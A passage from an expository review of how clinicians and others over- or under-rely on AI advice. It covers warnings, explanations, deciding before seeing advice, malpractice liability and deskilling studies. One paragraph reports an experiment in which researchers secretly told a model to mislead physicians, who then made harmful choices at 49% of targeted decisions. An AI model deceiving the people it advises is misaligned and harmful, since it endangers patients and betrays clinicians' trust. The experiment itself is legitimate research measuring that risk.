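The easiest measure to add is a standing notice that the model can make mistakes. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026), Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students who saw the warning changed their answer 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

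The title claims more than the trial can show. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the trial measured how readily students took advice, not whether they caught errors. The students also rejected most of the advice with or without the warning, so the warning had little room to reduce acceptance. The confidence interval is also so wide that the warning could have halved the odds of changing an answer or more than doubled them.

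A differently worded reminder did better in an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo et al., 2024). The participants, 400 American online workers, answered logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated quantities, such as a number of chickpeas. They answered first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for this advice to be wrong half the time. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. A second group saw highlighting on words that GPT-4o had generated with low probability. A third got the model's reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

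The table covers the logic questions where people had first disagreed with the model. A good decision means accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. The last column gives the estimated share of good decisions if 80% of the advice were right and people behaved the same way.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Good decisions, half the advice right | Good decisions, 80% right |
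|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 64% | 68% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 57% | 54% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 61% | 59% |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both look helpful when half the advice is wrong. If more of the advice were right, they would do more harm than good, because people would reject too many right answers. The fall in accepted right answers could be due to chance, but a hospital would want to rule out a real fall before adopting either measure.

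Of the three measures, only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. Participants answered just a few questions each, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day. Blanchard and colleagues similarly conclude in their review that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

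On the experiment's logic questions, people's confidence rose more after bad decisions about whether to follow the advice than after good ones, so a hospital shouldn't judge a measure by how confident its doctors feel.

A model can also express doubt about a particular answer. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a medical search tool that used phrases of uncertainty. Later work has mostly found that such phrases reduce reliance, but the reduction helps only if the model expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than its right ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which adjusting a model's explanations to match its internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's real accuracy.

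A little evidence comes from ordinary use. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, users asked for support slightly more often, relative to disagreeing outright, when answers were uncertain. Asking for support is a sensible response to doubt, but the users were asking the same model that had given the answer.

### Explanations and sources

In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to study when explanations reduce overreliance. Liu and Gao summarise the finding as showing that explanations help when checking the answer is much easier than finding it. For example, following a route drawn through a maze is quicker than solving the maze, but checking an explanation of a diagnosis can take nearly as long as making the diagnosis.

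In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place, which makes the test more realistic than most.

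| | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.

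Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the bare diagnosis doesn't. With the reasoning, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, no less often than with little or no explanation. They followed more of the correct diagnoses, so the reasoning may have reduced underreliance instead.

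Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also gave the radiologists more right diagnoses to follow. The step-by-step format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was not significant on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, so a few unusual cases could have affected the results.

The poor result for the list is surprising because doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Perhaps a list looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives.

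Explanations carry more risk for beginners. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations made junior medical students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations were not significantly better than none.

Sources have a better record than explanations because they make an answer easier to check. An explanation comes from the same model as the answer and will usually agree with it, whereas a source can contradict it. But a doctor has to open the source to check the answer, and Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations increased trust even when they supported the answer weakly. Showing the relevant passage or test result beside each claim would remove the need to open the source.

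### Deciding before seeing the advice

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. It reduced overreliance but required extra effort. People who have already given an answer may also be reluctant to change it when the advice is right.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) measured both effects in 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The good recommendation said that silence alone was weak evidence of disengagement, while the misleading one said that the student wasn't engaged. Half the recommendations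 each trainee saw were misleading.

| | Decided first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Fully copied the misleading advice | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Unlike most of these experiments, this one included a group without AI. When the advice was misleading, trainees who saw it before deciding did worse than that group, while those who decided first did about as well. Both AI groups did better than the group without AI when the advice was good. Deciding first therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm from bad advice while keeping much of the benefit of good advice.

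It is still unclear how much deciding first hurts performance when the advice is good. The table shows a loss of 1 point, compared with a gain of 16 points when the advice is misleading. If those effects held at any error rate, deciding first would help on balance once more than about 6% of the advice was wrong. Adjusting for trainees' earlier performance raises the estimated loss to about 4 or 5 points and the threshold to about 22%. Neither loss is statistically distinguishable from zero. Many clinical models are probably wrong less than 22% of the time, so it matters which estimate is closer to the truth.

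In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the model's opinion first. The difference could be due to chance, but one would expect a small drop in scores when the model is usually right. Since a missed error can do far more harm than a rejected right answer, a hospital might still have clinicians answer first for dangerous decisions, but not for routine ones.

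Some doctors already try to take ideas from AI without deferring to it. A trainee GP interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German study, said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." An interview can't establish whether the trainee manages this in practice.

### Training people on particular failures

Everyone in the traffic-light trial had taken at least ten hours of AI training, so, like Qazi and colleagues' first trial, it can't show what training adds. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that doctors may benefit more from a model's help when they also get AI training, but it bases this on other studies and didn't test it.

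Training may work better if it covers the failures of a particular system. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In three kinds of task, they became better at detecting its errors and deciding when to rely on it. A doctor who knows that the hospital's summary tool often omits drugs prescribed elsewhere, for instance, could check for those drugs and trust the rest of the summary. Knowing only that models make mistakes would give the doctor no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

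Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for this approach promising but limited. The approach also requires the hospital to know where its model fails and to update the lesson when the provider changes the model.

### What jurors punish

Doctors have to think about lawsuits as well as accuracy. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2026) asked 282 people to act as jurors in an imaginary case in which an AI system correctly flagged a patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered permanent brain damage.

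Among participants who read that a radiologist had looked at a scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% (106 of 142) thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The figure was 53% (74 of 140) among those who read that the radiologist had also looked at the scan before seeing the result. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the participants were responding to the procedure. The study didn't test whether reading a scan twice prevents mistakes.

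The team's earlier experiment, with more than 1,300 participants, helps explain why liability encourages deference to AI. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that about 56% of participants sided with the patient when a radiologist working without AI missed a bleed. The share fell to half when the AI also missed the bleed and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

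A radiologist who believes that an AI's warning is a false alarm may still follow it for fear of being sued. If they overrule the AI and are wrong, its correct answer becomes evidence against them. If they defer to it and are wrong, the patient has an unnecessary scan, but a lawsuit is much less likely. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then face anxiety, discomfort and extra tests. Improving radiologists' judgement won't fix this, since they may already suspect that the AI is wrong.

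A recorded first reading makes it safer for the doctor to disagree with the AI, and Yan's results suggest that it may also improve the decision. But it takes time, and a hurried first look could become a formality that protects the doctor without helping the patient. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the researchers consider reduced automation bias only a theoretical benefit of double reading. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the problem. Real jurors, unlike these participants, also hear experts and discuss the case with each other.

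In the earlier experiment, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong also changed their judgments. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. A hospital therefore has both a legal and a medical reason to measure its system's error rate.

A disclaimer gives an organisation limited protection. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

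### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a 72-year-old woman comes to a clinic with a fever and a cough. A model reads her record and the nurse's note, then drafts a diagnosis, a prescription, advice on whether she can go home, and a letter for her. The procedure below combines the best-supported measures, though nobody has tested them together.

Before opening the draft, the doctor examines her and writes in the record: "Probably pneumonia, breathing fast, may need hospital." The software doesn't pass this note to the model, because Everett and colleagues found that a model's answer moves towards the clinician's. The doctor then opens the draft, which recommends treatment at home with amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and has a green traffic light beside it.

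| In the draft | What the doctor does | Checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the letter | Accepts it after one reading | The final treatment plan |
| Pneumonia | Verifies | The examination and a chest X-ray |
| No known allergies | Verifies every time | The patient's own account |
| Dose of amoxicillin | Lets software verify | The hospital's drug guide and a recent kidney test |
| Treat at home | Verifies | A severity score from today's measurements |

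Two lines turn out to be wrong. The patient says that penicillin once made her face swell, so the doctor chooses a different antibiotic. The advice to treat her at home came from CURB-65, a standard score that gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. The model gave her one point, for her age, which usually means treatment at home. But the nurse hadn't recorded her breathing rate, and the model had scored it as normal. The doctor counts 32 breaths a minute, above the cut-off of 30, which raises her score to two. The usual advice at that score is to consider hospital.

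The green light did not help with either error, because all three rating models had the same incomplete information. The doctor checked these lines because a mistake in them could be dangerous and the patient was there to provide independent evidence. A clumsy sentence in the letter would do little harm, so one reading is enough.

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians made decisions with a model that the researchers had secretly told to mislead them, so asking the model "are you sure?" would not have counted as a check. The physicians made harmful choices at 49% of the decision points the model targeted, compared with 2% when the researchers had told the model to help.

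The procedure also has to keep people from rejecting right answers. If the X-ray had supported pneumonia but the doctor still preferred another diagnosis, the doctor would need to name a finding that favoured it or order a test to tell the two apart. A feeling that the model was wrong would be a reason to check its answer, but not enough to overrule it.

The record should keep the doctor's first line and the time it was written, along with the model's version and unedited draft. The doctor then adds what changed and why: "Patient reports facial swelling with penicillin. Breathing rate 32, counted by me. Admit." Software can fill in most of the rest, including a flag on every older copy of the false allergy line. If the patient sues, the hospital can show what the doctor thought before seeing the advice. It can also search for other patients whose missing measurements the model treated as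 normal.

The hospital can run reliance drills with past cases to find out whether doctors keep checking, and have the software withdraw each case before any order goes out. Some cases should come with wrong advice and others with right advice, so that the drills measure both how often doctors accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Some of the wrong advice should have a green light, to test whether doctors still make the checks that the light can't replace.

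Suppose the doctors in one department accept 10 of 40 wrong recommendations and reject 4 of 40 right ones. Their overreliance rate is 25% (95% confidence interval roughly 14% to 40%) and their underreliance rate is 10% (roughly 4% to 23%). These intervals are narrow enough to show that the department has a problem, but each doctor would have seen too few of the cases to be judged individually.

The lower figure, the rate at which doctors reject right recommendations, may be the more serious one. If the model is right 95% of the time, the doctors reject 95 right recommendations and about 38 wrong ones in every 1,000. The hospital should find out what they did after rejecting the right ones. If they ordered a test and returned to the right answer, the rejections mostly wasted time and money. If they replaced right diagnoses with wrong ones, the hospital should limit when they can overrule the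 model without new evidence, then repeat the evaluation to see whether both rates improve.

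## Does long reliance weaken the ability to check?

The doctor who treated the 72-year-old woman caught the model's mistakes because she could examine a patient and score pneumonia without it. If years of using a model weaken that ability, human review will protect patients only as long as today's doctors keep their skills. The security engineers' fallback of working without the model also depends on skills they could lose. Emanuel and colleagues count doctors' loss of skill as a reason to let AI decide alone. A hospital that followed this advice would struggle to bring doctors back as reviewers, because they would be out of practice.

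### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the video, and from then on they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing 795 from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

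The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused it, because other things changed too and the study included no clinics without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

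Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their rate before they had it. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors lost more skill in three months than the software could replace, or fewer of the later patients had adenomas.

About two-thirds of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. An unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to drop when measured again. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other published criticisms, including that detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall significantly.

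*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
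| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed clearly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but three of those with below-average rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the improvement almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the procedures. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the study doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

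Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may look less carefully while they are used to the software and recover afterwards. But the software didn't measurably help the experienced Norwegians, who may have relied on it too little to lose anything. The less experienced Norwegians had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss. The Norwegian study had no comparison group either.

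Both studies concern tools that mark images, not language models. A doctor with polyp software still steers the camera and watches the screen, but a language model can take over the reasoning. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research on pilots which found that automation left manual skills largely intact but weakened the ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If doctors respond the same way, a language model could do more damage than polyp software to the skills a reviewer needs.

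### Learning with a language model

The most direct evidence on language models comes from programming. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial from Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did two tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone could search the web, then took a quiz without AI.

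According to Anthropic, the engineers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who didn't averaged 67%. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. The engineers without AI had more practice at this, because they ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group.

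The result also varied with how people used the assistant.

| How the engineer used AI | Engineers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
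| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have both asked more questions and learned more. The trial also covered about an hour of learning, and the engineers were told to finish as fast as possible. An engineer who needed Trio for a job might have gone back to study it.

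A trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students provides stronger evidence that the type of help matters. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), access to ordinary GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. The researchers assigned the type of help at random, so the students' own choices can't explain the difference.

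Other trials have found different overall effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people in which those who had used AI did worse and gave up more often once they had to work alone. In a trial of 120 people that Fan describes, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But in another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided scores and most of the gain remained after a week, so a language model can evidently teach people as well as do their work for them.

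In medicine, recent trials have mostly tested models as study aids. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (2026) pooled nine trials with 609 participants and found no clear difference in clinical skills, with very low certainty. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* (2026), first-year residents who studied with ChatGPT did better on an exam soon afterwards, especially if teachers guided them. These trials provide little evidence about trainees who work with a model all day, because revising with a chatbot is very different from having one draft every diagnosis.

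### Skills that never form

The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had never used Trio, so they had no skill in it to lose. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) calls the failure to develop an ability "never-skilling", as distinct from deskilling, and credits both terms to Berzin and Topol. It can happen to senior people too, since a doctor with 20 years' experience is still a beginner with a disease they have never seen. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that they learn fewer new programming languages when they work with AI.

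Never-skilling is harder to detect than skill loss because a clinic can compare an experienced doctor's unaided detection rate with last year's, but a new doctor has no earlier rate. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors who catch 60% of a model's errors. Each year five of them retire and are replaced by doctors who trained with AI and catch 40%. After ten years the hospital's average is 50%, although no doctor's own rate has fallen.

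The trainees' daily work may not reveal the problem either. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two engineers with the highest average score had the assistant write their code, and so did the four who delegated everything. An employer who saw only the finished programs couldn't have told the two groups apart. Fan makes the same point about the usage data that AI companies publish, which record what people produce with a model but not what they could do without it.

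*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site that doesn't enforce restrictions on AI. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who were also on the rosters of elite contests that ban AI. The study is observational, but its results are consistent with the idea that these contests select people who use AI to practise more rather than less.

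### Skills worth losing

If a dependable tool does a job better, people may have better uses for their time than keeping up the old skill. Few people mind, for example, that accountants can no longer add long columns of figures in their heads. An expert's comment on the Polish study, published by the Science Media Centre, puts this side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". Radiologists who read less may lose some skill, but in the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, mammogram reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

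This reply holds only if patients do better with the tool than they did before it arrived. A trial can overstate that improvement if it starts after doctors have come to rely on the tool. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients. After a year with new software, they find them in 32% when it is on and 24% when it is off. A trial that starts then would measure a benefit of 8 percentage points, although the rate with the software is only 2 points higher than the original rate. If the software is off for more than a quarter of patients, the overall detection rate is lower than it was before. Budzyń and colleagues think something like this may have inflated the benefit in earlier trials of colonoscopy software.

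Relying on a tool safely after a skill has faded requires a way to notice the tool's failures without that skill. Blood sugar readings can reveal errors in insulin dosing. A wrong diagnosis of a rare disease may show no sign of error for months, and spotting it sooner takes the diagnostic skill that has faded. Language models make failures harder to notice because a provider can change a model after a hospital has tested it, and an attacker can tamper with it.

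A hospital could preserve a skill by keeping only some of its doctors in regular practice without AI. These doctors would test each new version of the model and take over in an emergency. There would have to be enough of them to treat the urgent patients on a day when the model is off.

### What a long trial would need

To find out whether doctors lose skills, researchers could randomly assign them to use a model for every case, to use it for most cases but regularly work alone, or to work without it. Every doctor would take the same unaided test at the start and every six months for about three years. Some test cases should include wrong advice from a model, because the ability to catch errors may fade at a different rate from the ability to diagnose. At the end, all of them would work without AI for a month and then retake the test. If their scores recovered, the problem would be a temporary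 habit that refresher practice could fix.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI in random order. This would separate the effect of AI from other changes over time. But a doctor who loses a skill in the first period still has that loss in the second, so a trial with separate groups would give a clearer answer about lasting damage.

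The trial would need many doctors, not just many patients. If all doctors were equally good, about 820 colonoscopies per group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the experienced Norwegian doctors' rates ranged from 12% to 37% before they used any AI, so a few unusual doctors could decide the result of a small trial.

Researchers could randomly assign whole training programmes to introduce AI either from the first day or only after trainees pass a test without it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026) suggests delaying access in roughly this way. A third group could use AI from the start but get feedback on how much work they hand over to it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that such feedback improved learners' later test scores. The trial would have to follow trainees until they practise independently, which takes five years or more in many specialties.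 It would also have to start soon, while some programmes are still willing to train people without AI.

Keeping the comparison group away from AI would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and researchers cannot monitor trainees' screens for five years. They would therefore need records of what each trainee asked a model to do. Fan proposes linking such records, with the users' consent, to tests they take without AI.
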